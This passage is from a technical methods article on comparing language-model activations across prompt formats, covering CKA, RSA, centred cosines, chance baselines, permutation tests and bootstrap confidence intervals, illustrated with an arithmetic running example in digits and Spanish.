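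Retrieval is a simple check that compares activations in their shared coordinates. For each problem in digits, researchers can find the closest centred activation among the Spanish prompts and see whether it belongs to the same problem. Format B passes this test for all three problems, while the rotated version fails on all of them.

The model could answer equally well despite a rotation, because the next layer might contain other neurons that read the rotated arrangement correctly. But researchers looking for a shared circuit would still want to know that different neurons were performing the computation.

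The same number means different things on different measures. In the column of reassigned points, where the problems are in the wrong places, CKA is 0.70 and RSA is −0.50. With so few problems, neither score means much by itself, and even with 200 problems, researchers need to know what score unrelated activations would produce.

### Logic circuits in 15 formats

These distinctions change how to interpret the study by Yang and colleagues, in which Qwen3-32B's activations formed one cluster per format. They generated random circuits of 12 to 16 logic gates and asked the model how many outputs would change if one input flipped. The formats included English, Boolean expressions, a hardware description and a matrix of connections.

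One of their statistics for the token-averaged activations is the silhouette score. For each point $i$ it is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is the average distance to the other points in the same cluster and $b_i$ is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight, distant clusters. At the last of the model's 64 layers, with formats as the clusters, the average was 0.93. The differences between formats also accounted for 96.8% of the variance.

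Yang and colleagues conclude that the model assigns each format to its own subspace when it reads the prompt and "never merges these subspaces". They attribute the remaining 3.2% of the variance to the logical content. In their view, the clusters would overlap if the model represented logic circuits independently of format.

In the invented example, formats A and B have a silhouette score of 0.86 and 97.4% of their variance lies between formats, but they are identical apart from an offset. Adding (10, 10) to the reassigned points gives the same two figures, although the problems are now in the wrong places. Both statistics use each point's position and format but not which problem it represents, so they cannot show whether the formats arrange the problems alike.

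To find that out, researchers have to divide the variance further. An activation can be written as

$$x_{fp}=m+u_f+w_p+e_{fp},$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $u_f$ is the effect of the format, $w_p$ is the effect that the problem has in every format, and $e_{fp}$ is whatever is specific to that problem in that format. The 3.2% combines $w_p$ and $e_{fp}$. If it were all $w_p$, the 15 formats would arrange the problems identically, and if it were nearly all $e_{fp}$, they would have almost nothing in common. In the invented example, 8 of the 308 units of variance lie within the formats. For A and B, all 8 belong to $w_p$. With the reassigned points, only 2 do.

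The figures at earlier layers also suggest that much of the separation comes from the wording. At layer 0, where the model has looked up a vector for each token but has not yet done any computation on the circuit, the silhouette score was already 0.944 and the share of variance between formats was 97.8%. An average over tokens reflects several differences between the formats. They use different symbols, their average length ranges from 253 tokens for Boolean expressions to 1,988 for the matrix, and the printed prompts name their own format ("This problem is expressed in Netlist Language").

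The accuracy results don't support the argument either. The model solved over 80% of the problems in seven of the formats, from 83.75% in a compact gate notation to 100% in Boolean expressions, but only 12.5% in its worst format. With an average silhouette of 0.93, there can be little overlap even among the formats it handled well, so separate clusters cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

The study shows that the format has a large effect on the averaged activations and that this effect persists at the last layer. In raw distance, then, the formats don't converge. We still don't know whether the part of the activations that depends on the problem converges in these circuits. Computing CKA or centred cosines on the same activations would be an easy way to start finding out.

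### Finding the transformation between two prompts

Researchers can estimate which transformation relates two sets of activations, instead of choosing in advance which transformations to ignore. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) does this with a series of increasingly flexible maps. Each map takes the activation $x$ for a text or image under one prompt and predicts the activation for the same text or image under another.

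| Map | Prediction | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x+b$ | a constant shift |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | $b+c\,(x-a)Q$ | also turning, reflecting and resizing |
| Rotation with axis scaling | $b+(x-a)QD$ | also a separate scale for each rotated axis |
| Affine | $b+(x-a)M$ | any linear mixing of the coordinates |
| Nonlinear | $b+g(x-a)$ | a small neural network |

Here $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $c$ is a single number, $D$ has entries only on its diagonal and $M$ is any matrix. Each map includes the previous one as a special case. They fitted the maps on four fifths of the items and tested them on the rest with

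$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i-f(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i-x_i\rVert^2},$$

which is the share of the change between the prompts that the map predicts. In the invented example, a translation from A to B would score 1. From A to its rotated version, a translation would score 0 and a rotation 1.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared representations at the final position in three language models and three models that also take images. They mainly compared different questions about the same material, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", which are not prompt variants in the sense used here. Translation explained the largest share of the change in representations, especially in early layers. Affine maps added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, both mainly in the middle and late layers.

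They then tested whether applying the maps changed the models' answers. While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its activation at one layer with the mapped version and let it continue. Translation alone moved the answers substantially towards those for the other prompt, and adding rotation moved them further. Neither map changes RSA based on distances, so the researchers left both out of their plot of geometric scores. This form of RSA therefore ignores, by design, a difference that can change a model's output.

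In one set of examples, the researchers showed LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images, a picture and asked it for the capital of France. They then mapped the activation towards the one for "How many people are in this image?" With translation, which shifts every activation by the same amount, the model stopped answering "Paris" and answered "two" for picture after picture. The shift seems to have conveyed the task of counting people but not the number in each picture. With rotation and scaling, the model's answer varied with the picture and matched the answer produced by the real activation in five of seven cases.

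To test paraphrases, Cheng and Kriegeskorte reworded the second question in three ways. They fitted each map from the first question to a reworded version of the second, then tested it against the original wording. In all but the earliest layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was given stories and questions about emotion, these maps did about as well as maps fitted to the original wording. In LLaVA-OneVision, which was given questions about artistic style, they came close only in the deeper layers. The results are plotted as curves, without exact figures.

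This is evidence that rewording an instruction changes the activations less than asking another question does. However, the score is relative to the distance between the activations for two different questions. If that distance is large, two wordings could differ in many details and still score well. Fitting one wording's activations directly to the other's would better show whether they converge.

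In the running example, researchers could fit the maps from digits to Spanish on 160 problems and test them on the other 40. If a translation (adding the same vector to every activation) fit nearly as well as the more flexible maps, the formats would differ by little more than an offset. A large gain from rotation would suggest that what the next layer reads has changed despite a high CKA. Testing on new problems is essential because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters and an affine map has nearly 17 million. With 160 problems, researchers would probably have to reduce the activations to a few dozen dimensions first.

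### Directions for a single property

Researchers may care about one property more than about the whole arrangement, such as whether the model represents "addition rather than subtraction" in the same way in digits and in Spanish. A natural way to test this is to average the activations for each side of the contrast and take the difference,

$$v_f=\mu_f^{\text{add}}-\mu_f^{\text{sub}},$$

then compute the cosine between the vectors from two formats. Any constant offset appears in both averages and cancels. Unlike CKA, the cosine still registers a rotation.

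In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built such vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as comforting and tormenting, using 1,000 synthetic stories per concept. They presented every story in five ways: as plain text, after a description of the two concepts, as a user's message, as the model's reply to a request for a story, and as its reply to a request that describes the concepts. They averaged activations over only the story's tokens, leaving out the first 50.

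The vectors changed little between formats. In Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, their average cosine was between 0.897 and 0.983, depending on the model and the pair of formats. Vectors from two separate halves of the stories had cosines of 0.994 to 0.995, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference between formats. The lowest cosines overstate the effect of the prompt. They compare plain text with a reply that follows a description of the concepts, and the vectors for these two formats came from different versions of each model, before and after instruction tuning.

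The changes that did occur followed a pattern. For each change of format, ten directions accounted for 71 to 75% of the total movement of the 1,036 vectors, compared with the 0.2 to 0.3% expected if movement were equal in all directions. Each concept's vector also tended to move in a similar direction under different changes of format, with cosines of 0.47 to 0.59. The vectors for verbosity, working backwards from a goal and mentioning one's training moved most, while those for violence and comforting barely moved. Scherbakov and colleagues suggest that a new format changes the register of the text and rotates the directions that encode register.

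These formats only change what surrounds a story, so they are a milder test than replacing "44" with "cuarenta y cuatro". Changing the language of the stories is a harder test. When Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from stories in one of five languages with vectors from the other four, the median cosine was 0.95 to 0.96. Vectors from stories by two different AI models had a cosine of only 0.87. It is a little surprising that changing the author altered the directions more than changing the language did.

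Averages over a thousand stories can hide a lot of variation between individual stories, and estimating the vectors takes a lot of data. Two vectors for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 when each came from 8 stories per side, and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 per side. The running example has 100 additions and 100 subtractions, and arithmetic prompts vary less than stories do. Researchers should still split the problems in half and compare the digit vectors from each half before they interpret a cosine of 0.9 between the digit and Spanish vectors.

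### Separating meaning from wording

Centring removes only a constant offset, but wording can also affect some problems more than others. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) propose a way to find directions unaffected by such differences. They start from one prompt and collect variants that keep its meaning and variants that change it. For "What is the official language of France?", "Which language holds official status in France?" keeps the meaning, while "What is the national currency of France?" changes it.

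For each variant they record how far the final-position activation moves from the original, $\Delta z$. They then average the products $\Delta z\,\Delta z^{\top}$ over the paraphrases, which gives a matrix $S_{\text{same}}$, and over the variants with another meaning, which gives $S_{\text{diff}}$. The directions they want are those with a high ratio

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{v^{\top}S_{\text{diff}}\,v}{v^{\top}(S_{\text{same}}+\epsilon I)\,v}.$$

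Activations move a lot along such a direction when the meaning changes and little when only the wording changes. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

If we treat A and B in the invented example as two wordings, the method would choose the direction $(1,-1)$. Along it, the three problems have the values 1, −1 and 0 in both formats without centring. But the method would discard the direction $(1,1)$ because the format affects it, and so would lose the differences between problems along that direction, which centring keeps.

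Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method on 1,400 groups of prompts and nine models of 4 to 16 billion parameters. In the three groups for which they give figures, only 1 to 2% of the squared distance between the averages of different groups lay outside the chosen directions. This share is very small given that the method keeps at most 32 of several thousand dimensions, and a few high-variance directions might partly explain why.

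They also intervened on the models by replacing an activation's component along the chosen directions with the component from another prompt. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.034 to 0.052 when the other prompt was a paraphrase, 0.337 to 0.427 when it was related but had a different meaning, and nearly 1 when it was unrelated. So the information along the chosen directions affects the output and is similar across paraphrases.

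The rest of the activation is harder to interpret. When Dasgupta and colleagues replaced this part instead, the divergence was 0.118 to 0.149 if the replacement came from a paraphrase, and about the same if it came from a prompt with a different meaning. They acknowledge that this part probably still contains some meaning as well as wording. Oddly, a replacement from an unrelated prompt changed the output less than one from a paraphrase, with a divergence of at most 0.105 in the groups they report.

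Each group also has its own set of directions, which the researchers estimated from ten paraphrases and ten prompts with another meaning. The directions therefore describe variation around a single prompt, and the study offers no universal set that separates meaning from wording. The method keeps 32 directions, but ten prompts can vary along at most ten, so it isn't clear what the other 22 contribute. The results hardly changed when the method kept only one or ten.

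In the running example, the paraphrases could be 44 + 22 in other formats and templates, and the changes of meaning could include 44 − 22. Researchers would have to test the chosen directions on prompts not used to choose them, as Dasgupta and colleagues did. Otherwise high similarity along those directions would be guaranteed, because the method selects directions that have it.

### Which measure for which question

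| Question about digits and Spanish | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How large a mark does the format leave? | share of variance between formats, or silhouette score |
| Does the next layer receive nearly the same input? | raw cosine and distance, after applying that layer's normalization |
| Does a problem give the same activation once the offset is gone? | cosine after centring, or retrieval of the matching problem |
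| Do the formats agree on which problems resemble each other? | CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance |
| Do they agree on each problem's closest relatives? | nearest-neighbour overlap |
| Is the difference a shift, a rotation or something more complicated? | nested maps, tested on new problems |
| Does one property have the same direction in both? | cosine between differences of averages |

For most questions about convergence within a single model, the centred cosine seems the best default, because it removes the offset and keeps the shared coordinates. CKA is worth reporting alongside it. If both are high, the formats arrange the problems similarly and in the same directions. A high CKA with a low centred cosine would suggest that the arrangement is preserved but rotated, and the next step would be to fit the rotation. The size of the offset is also worth reporting, since Cheng and Kriegeskorte's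 interventions show that a constant shift can be enough to change what a model does.

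## What score unrelated computations would get

Researchers can tell little from a similarity score until they know what unrelated activations would have scored. Two matrices of random numbers, each with 200 rows and 4,096 columns, would have a CKA of about 0.95. If the digit and Spanish activations at some layer, which have the same shape, also scored 0.95, that would be little evidence that the model arranges the 200 problems alike in both formats.

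### Two random matrices

Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. $X$ is $N$ by $P_1$ and $Y$ is $N$ by $P_2$, with one row per prompt. CKA is the cosine between their $N$-by-$N$ tables of dot products, so we only need to work out what those tables contain.

In the first table, each diagonal entry is the dot product of an activation with itself. It is a sum of $P_1$ squares, so it is close to $P_1$. Every other entry is a sum of $P_1$ products that are negative as often as positive, so it averages 0 and has a typical size of $\sqrt{P_1}$. The squared entries of the table add up to about

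$$N P_1^2 + N^2 P_1 = N P_1 (P_1 + N),$$

and the same holds for the second table with $P_2$. When we multiply the two tables entry by entry, the diagonals contribute about $N P_1 P_2$ and the other products cancel on average. Dividing by the sizes of the tables gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{N P_1 P_2}{\sqrt{N P_1 (P_1+N)\; N P_2 (P_2+N)}} = \sqrt{\frac{P_1 P_2}{(P_1+N)(P_2+N)}}.$$

With $N = 200$ and $P_1 = P_2 = 4{,}096$, this is $4{,}096/4{,}296 \approx 0.95$. The diagonal entries, which compare each prompt with itself, are about 4,096, and the others are about 64 in size. The diagonal therefore makes up about 95% of each table's sum of squared entries, so the score mostly reflects each prompt's similarity to itself.

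*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation that simplifies to the same expression with $N+1$ in place of $N$. The extra 1 comes from summing the squared entries of each table exactly rather than approximately, and it doesn't affect the first three decimals here. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 for unrelated random matrices with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, which is the value the formula predicts.

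More prompts would reduce the baseline, but slowly. With 4,096 prompts it would still be 0.5, and lowering it to 0.05 would take about 78,000.

### Why real activations score lower

The 4,096 coordinates of a real activation don't vary independently. A common way to count how many directions matter is the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

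where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10, and a single dominant direction gives a ratio near 1.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that this effective dimension determines the baseline. If we average CKA over every possible way of matching the problems in one format with those in the other, the result is exactly

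$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{N-1}.$$

The random matrices above have a participation ratio of about 190, close to the maximum of 199 for 200 centred rows, and $190/199$ is again 0.95. The baseline would be 0.10 with 20 effective dimensions in each format, and 0.01 with two, as in layers where two directions hold nearly all the variance.

The baseline can therefore differ a lot between layers, and between pairs of formats at the same layer. A CKA of 0.6 is well above chance if both formats have 10 effective dimensions, but only slightly above the average chance score if they have 100. A raw score can also rise from one layer to the next because the activations spread into more dimensions.

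### The debiased estimator

Since the diagonals cause the problem, one solution is to leave them out. Let $K$ and $L$ be the two tables of dot products before centring, and let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the same tables with zeros on the diagonal. The debiased estimator replaces the numerator of CKA with

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(N-1)(N-2)}-\frac{2}{N-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right],$$

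where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}.$$

The first term in the brackets multiplies the two tables entry by entry, using only pairs of different problems. The other two terms apply the centring without reintroducing each problem's comparison with itself.

Ordinary CKA can't be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares. Without the diagonals, the numerator can have either sign, and it is negative if problems that are close together in one format tend to be far apart in the other. Slightly negative scores are also normal for unrelated activations, because their scores average 0.

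Debiasing lowered the score for Tang and colleagues' random matrices from 0.976 to 0.001. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased scores of at most 0.00054 for deliberately mismatched pairs. That test was easier because it used 25,000 samples and at most 2,048 features, and even ordinary CKA between random matrices of that size would be below 0.08.

Murphy and colleagues showed that the correction matters for real data. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI recordings and not at all for MEG recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings and small but positive for the correctly ordered fMRI data. Most of the similarity measured by ordinary CKA therefore did not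 depend on which picture a person was seeing.

### When only some features are recorded

Debiased CKA corrects for having a limited number of prompts. It does not correct for having recorded only some of the features, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. Neuroscientists always face this problem because they can record only a small part of a brain region. If $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the participation ratios of the full populations, then the expected score is approximately

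$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}\;\times\;\text{true CKA}.$$

Two perfectly aligned populations with 300 dimensions would score only about 0.40 on debiased CKA if researchers recorded 200 neurons from each. The numerator compares different neurons, but each term in the denominator compares a set of neurons with itself, which makes the denominator too large.

The correction that Chun and colleagues propose leaves out the cases where a neuron is paired with itself. If $\Phi_{i\alpha}$ is the response of neuron $\alpha$ to input $i$, they replace each product $K_{ij}K_{lm}$ in the denominator with

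$$\frac{1}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{\alpha\neq\beta}\Phi_{i\alpha}\Phi_{j\alpha}\Phi_{l\beta}\Phi_{m\beta}.$$

The estimators were tested on two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of one monkey, where the true score should be 1. The debiased estimator gave scores well below 1 that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator came close to 1 even with few electrodes. The new estimator still has a small bias, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

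This correction seems unnecessary for the residual stream, since researchers record all 4,096 coordinates. It would matter if they compared only 100 of a layer's thousands of MLP neurons and wanted to draw conclusions about the whole layer. If they used the same 100 neurons in both formats, the numerator would also pair neurons with themselves, and the estimator has a version for that case.

### An untrained model can score well above zero

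Mismatched prompts would get a debiased score of 0 on average, but models that compute nothing useful can score much higher on matched prompts. Tang and colleagues gave 200 TruthfulQA questions to seven language models that were not derived from one another and compared their activations at the last token. Debiased CKA averaged 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average was still 0.46.

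The random models had learned nothing, so their similarity must have come from the questions and the shared transformer architecture. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) fed the same Gaussian noise to unrelated random networks and found that CKA was zero after correcting for chance. The results probably differ because real questions share words and endings, which random weights partly preserve, whereas noise has no such structure.

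This suggests a second baseline for the running example, the score from running the same prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with randomized weights. The problems 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 share two number tokens when written in digits and several word tokens when written in Spanish, so their representations could easily be close together in both formats even if the model does no arithmetic. The trained model's score is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline.

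### The permutation null

Debiasing is specific to CKA and a few related measures. Shuffling works for any measure and relies only on the data. For the digit and Spanish activations, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score with every problem correctly matched. Call it $s_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the rows of the Spanish matrix, so that 44 + 22 in digits might now be matched with 73 − 31 in Spanish. The activations themselves stay the same, and so do their lengths and effective dimensions.
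3. Compute the score again, and repeat with new shuffles until there are $K$ shuffled scores. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with $s_{\text{obs}}$. The threshold $\tau$ for a 5% test is the score at position $\lceil 0.95(K+1)\rceil$ from the bottom, which is the 191st of 201 scores when $K = 200$.
5. Compute the p-value, which is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as $s_{\text{obs}}$, plus one, divided by $K+1$.

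The shuffled scores form the null distribution for a permutation test. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/201$, or about 0.005. The five templates of a problem have to be shuffled together because they are not independent. The simplest way to ensure this is to average over the templates before shuffling.

The measures differ a lot in what they score after shuffling:

| Measure | Average score over shuffles of 200 problems |
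|---|---|
| CKA | the square root of the two participation ratios' product, divided by 199 |
| Debiased CKA | 0 |
| RSA | about 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap with $k$ neighbours | $k/199$, or 0.05 for 10 neighbours |
| Cosine after centring | about 0 |
| Raw cosine | the average between unrelated problems in the two formats |

A p-value indicates whether the score is above chance but not by how much. For that, Gröger and colleagues define a calibrated score,

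$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest score the measure allows. If the threshold is 0.955, the observed CKA is 0.97 and the maximum is 1, the calibrated score is $0.015/0.045 \approx 0.33$. The observed score is a third of the way from the threshold to perfect similarity. A stricter test with a threshold of 0.96 would give 0.25, so the level of the test has to be reported alongside the score.

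Dividing by the distance from the baseline to 1 matters because the bias shrinks real differences as well as raising the score of unrelated activations. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of prompts, ordinary CKA tends to 1 as random features are added, even when the two representations share only part of their signal. Suppose the true CKA is 0.25. With 200 prompts and 4,096 independent features, the measured value would be about 0.965, compared with 0.953 for unrelated activations. That difference of 0.012 is about a quarter of the distance from 0.953 to 1.

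### What calibration did to claims of convergence between models

Gröger and colleagues developed the calibrated score to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even between models of images and models of text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers, and they did the same with the shuffled data.

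Before calibration, linear CKA with the vision models rose with the language model's capability (correlation 0.86). Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45 but barely changed the one for nearest-neighbour overlap with 10 neighbours, which went from 0.85 to 0.84. Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models become more alike in which items are close neighbours but not in the overall arrangement. After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly similar on both kinds of measure.

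Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about the overall arrangement. They argue that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how calibration treats a maximum over layers, since the chance level of that maximum rises with effective dimension. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration lowered the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from features of the individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction. They regard the question as open, which seems right.

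Both studies compare different models on the same material, so neither shows whether one model's activations converge across prompt variants. Within one model, activations have the same number of coordinates for every prompt format, so width can't explain why one pair of formats scores higher than another, but effective dimension still can.

### Shuffling within groups

Free shuffling tests only whether the two formats share any information about the problem. Suppose that 30% of each centred activation's squared length encodes whether the problem is an addition or a subtraction, in the same direction in both formats, and that the rest is unrelated between them. The average centred cosine between matched problems would be 0.3. After free shuffling it would be about 0, because half the pairs would combine an addition with a subtraction. The result would be highly significant even though the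 formats share no information about the numbers or the answer.

If researchers shuffle additions only with additions and subtractions only with subtractions, the shuffled scores in this example also average 0.3, and the apparent evidence disappears. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles when samples come in groups, to keep the p-values valid. They can also be used to test narrower claims:

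| Shuffle among problems with the same | Confound removed | What a significant score could still reflect | Problems left in place, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no restriction) | none | numbers, operation or answer | 1 of 200 |
| operation | operation | numbers or answer | 2 of 200 |
| answer | answer | numbers or operation | at most 70 of 200 |
| two numbers | numbers | operation or answer | about 150 of 200 |
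| operation and answer | both | numbers | at most 140 of 200 |

A random shuffle leaves an average of one member of each group in place, whatever the group's size. The last column follows from this, since the average number left in place equals the number of groups. In the blocks of four described earlier, every answer is both a sum and a difference of two-digit numbers, so it must lie between 20 and 89, which allows at most 70 different answers. Only pairs like 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 share both numbers, and each of the 50 blocks contains one such pair.

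When shuffling leaves many problems in place, the shuffled scores remain close to the observed one. The p-value is still valid, but the calibrated score will be too low because the threshold already includes much of the real similarity. Comparing a calibrated score from free shuffling with one from shuffling within answers would be misleading.

With very few groups, the test can't reach significance. Four pairs that can each be swapped or not allow 16 arrangements, so the p-value can't reliably fall below about 0.06. Five pairs allow 32, which is just enough for a 5% test. Keeping only correct answers greatly reduces the number of usable pairs. If a model solved 18% of the Spanish problems, and its successes were independent, it would solve both members of only one or two of the 50 same-number pairs.

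Researchers who care most about the strictest test could choose different problems, though they would lose most of the same-number pairs. Every answer from 24 to 85 has at least five additions and five subtractions with two-digit numbers, counting 10 + 14 and 14 + 10 separately. Using five of each for twenty such answers would also give 200 problems, and shuffling within both operation and answer would leave only 40 of them in place.

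The numbers and the operation together determine the problem, apart from the order of the numbers in a sum, so no shuffle can hold both fixed. A score above every null in the table could therefore come from activations that record the two numbers, the operation and the answer the same way in both formats, even if the steps in between differ.

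## Confidence intervals and tests

A permutation test can show that a similarity score is above chance, but it doesn't show how much the score would change with other problems or wordings. For that, researchers need a confidence interval, and its width depends on what they count as one observation. The scores, standard deviations and correlations in this section's running example are invented for illustration.

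### The unit of sampling

Each problem has five templates in digits and five in Spanish, which gives 25 cross-format pairs per problem and 5,000 in total. Suppose the pairs' similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the average would be $0.10/\sqrt{5000} \approx 0.0014$.

But the 25 pairs for 44 + 22 all involve the same numbers, so if one of them scores high, the others probably will too. With $m$ pairs per problem and a correlation of $\rho$ between pairs from the same problem, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

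$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If scores from the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of $1 + 24 \times 0.3 = 8.2$. The standard error rises to 0.0040, and the 5,000 pairs contain as much information as about 610 independent ones. Researchers can average each problem's 25 scores and treat the 200 averages as the data, which gives the same result without having to estimate the correlation.

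This correction still does not account for variation between templates. Each digit template appears in 1,000 of the pairs, so one that ends in an unusual token could lower all 1,000 scores. If template effects have a standard deviation of 0.03 in each format, they alone add a standard error of $\sqrt{0.03^2/5 + 0.03^2/5} \approx 0.019$. That is almost five times the corrected figure, and adding more problems would not reduce it.

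The problems aren't fully independent either, because they come in 50 blocks of four, and the problems within a block share numbers and answers. Treating the block as the unit of analysis is safer.

### Resampling problems, templates or both

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the sample as a stand-in for the population. Researchers draw 200 problems at random from their original 200, with replacement, so some problems appear several times and others not at all. They recompute the score, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. They can resample templates in the same way, in which case the interval describes uncertainty from the choice of templates rather than problems.

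| Units drawn again | Held fixed | The interval describes |
|---|---|---|
| problems (or blocks) | the five templates per format | new problems in these wordings |
| templates | the 200 problems | these problems in new wordings |
| both | neither | new problems in new wordings |

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they show several pictures to several people. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) simulated experiments that compared two models of the brain. The models were equally good over 1,000 stimuli, but each experiment used only a sample of those stimuli. Tests that allowed only for differences between people wrongly declared one model better in up to 60% of the simulations, and the error rate rose with the number of people. In the running example, resampling only the problems and then drawing a conclusion about wording in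 general would be the same mistake. Adding more problems would make the conclusion look more certain without making it more reliable.

Resampling both factors at once overestimates the variance. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance due to the choice of problems, $\sigma_t^2$ the variance due to the choice of templates, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance from noise and from templates that suit some problems better than others. The true variance is the sum of the three, but as Schütt and colleagues show, the simple two-factor bootstrap gives approximately

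$$\hat\sigma_{\text{both}}^2 \approx \sigma_p^2+\sigma_t^2+3\sigma_e^2.$$

If the three parts were equal, the interval would be about 29% too wide. Bootstrapping problems alone gives $\hat\sigma_p^2 \approx \sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2$, and bootstrapping templates alone gives $\hat\sigma_t^2 \approx \sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2$, so the surplus cancels in

$$2(\hat\sigma_p^2+\hat\sigma_t^2)-\hat\sigma_{\text{both}}^2.$$

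Five templates are very few for computing confidence intervals or running tests. A bootstrap over five units underestimates the variance of an average by a fifth. In simulations by Schütt and colleagues, the estimates became accurate at about 20 people and 40 stimuli, so the running example has enough blocks but far too few templates. A $t$-interval is better for small samples, but with five values it extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average, compared with 1.96 for a normal interval.

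Researchers also write their templates themselves, so the templates are not a random sample of possible wordings. Even a random sample could miss an important kind of wording. If the model processed one wording in five differently, there would be a $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ chance that five random templates included none of those wordings, and resampling the five could not reveal the omission. It is therefore safest to limit claims to the wordings tested.

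### Duplicated problems look perfectly similar

Drawing 200 problems with replacement from a set of 200 gives about 127 different ones on average. The rest are duplicates. Two copies of 44 + 22 are at distance zero in both digits and Spanish, so the distances for that pair match perfectly across the two formats regardless of what the model does. This distorts every measure that compares problems with one another.

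Bootstrap resampling raises the debiased CKA of unrelated random matrices of this size from 0 to about 0.95, as high as ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal entries, which compare each problem with itself. But a bootstrap resample repeats some problems, so on average 199 off-diagonal entries compare a problem with its own copy, and debiased CKA includes these.

| Measure | Unrelated activations, original sample | Same activations, resampled with replacement |
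|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA, 4,096 independent coordinates | 0 | about 0.95 |
| Debiased CKA, 20 effective dimensions | 0 | about 0.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.05 | about 0.14 |
| RSA with rank correlation | 0 | about 0.015 |
| Cosine after centring | 0 | about 0 |

Centred cosine is almost unaffected, because it compares each problem only with its own counterpart in the other format. For the other measures, a bootstrap interval that lies mostly or entirely above the observed score is a warning sign.

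Comparing bootstrap results at several sample sizes does not rule the problem out. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) drew 1,000 resamples with replacement at each of four sizes, from 500 to 5,000 image-text pairs, and measured each size's bias relative to the bootstrap average at 5,000. The standard errors were small, and the bias shrank as sample size grew. But the reference value also came from resampling with replacement, so this check can't detect any distortion that remains at 5,000.

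The simplest fix for RSA is to drop every distance between a problem and its own copy before comparing the two formats. Schütt and colleagues do this, and in their simulations it gave good estimates of how much results vary between samples of stimuli. The same fix is harder to apply to debiased CKA, because the constants in its formula are correct only when nothing but the diagonal is missing.

Another option is to draw subsamples without replacement, which contain no duplicates. For an average, the standard deviation of scores from random halves of the data estimates the full sample's standard error. For subsamples of $b$ out of $n$ units, researchers multiply the variance of the scores by $b/(n-b)$ to estimate the squared standard error. This also works approximately for smooth measures such as debiased CKA. Ordinary CKA is a poor choice because its bias is larger in smaller samples.

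The jackknife leaves out one unit at a time. If $s_{(i)}$ is the score without unit $i$, and $\bar s$ is the average of these scores, the standard error is

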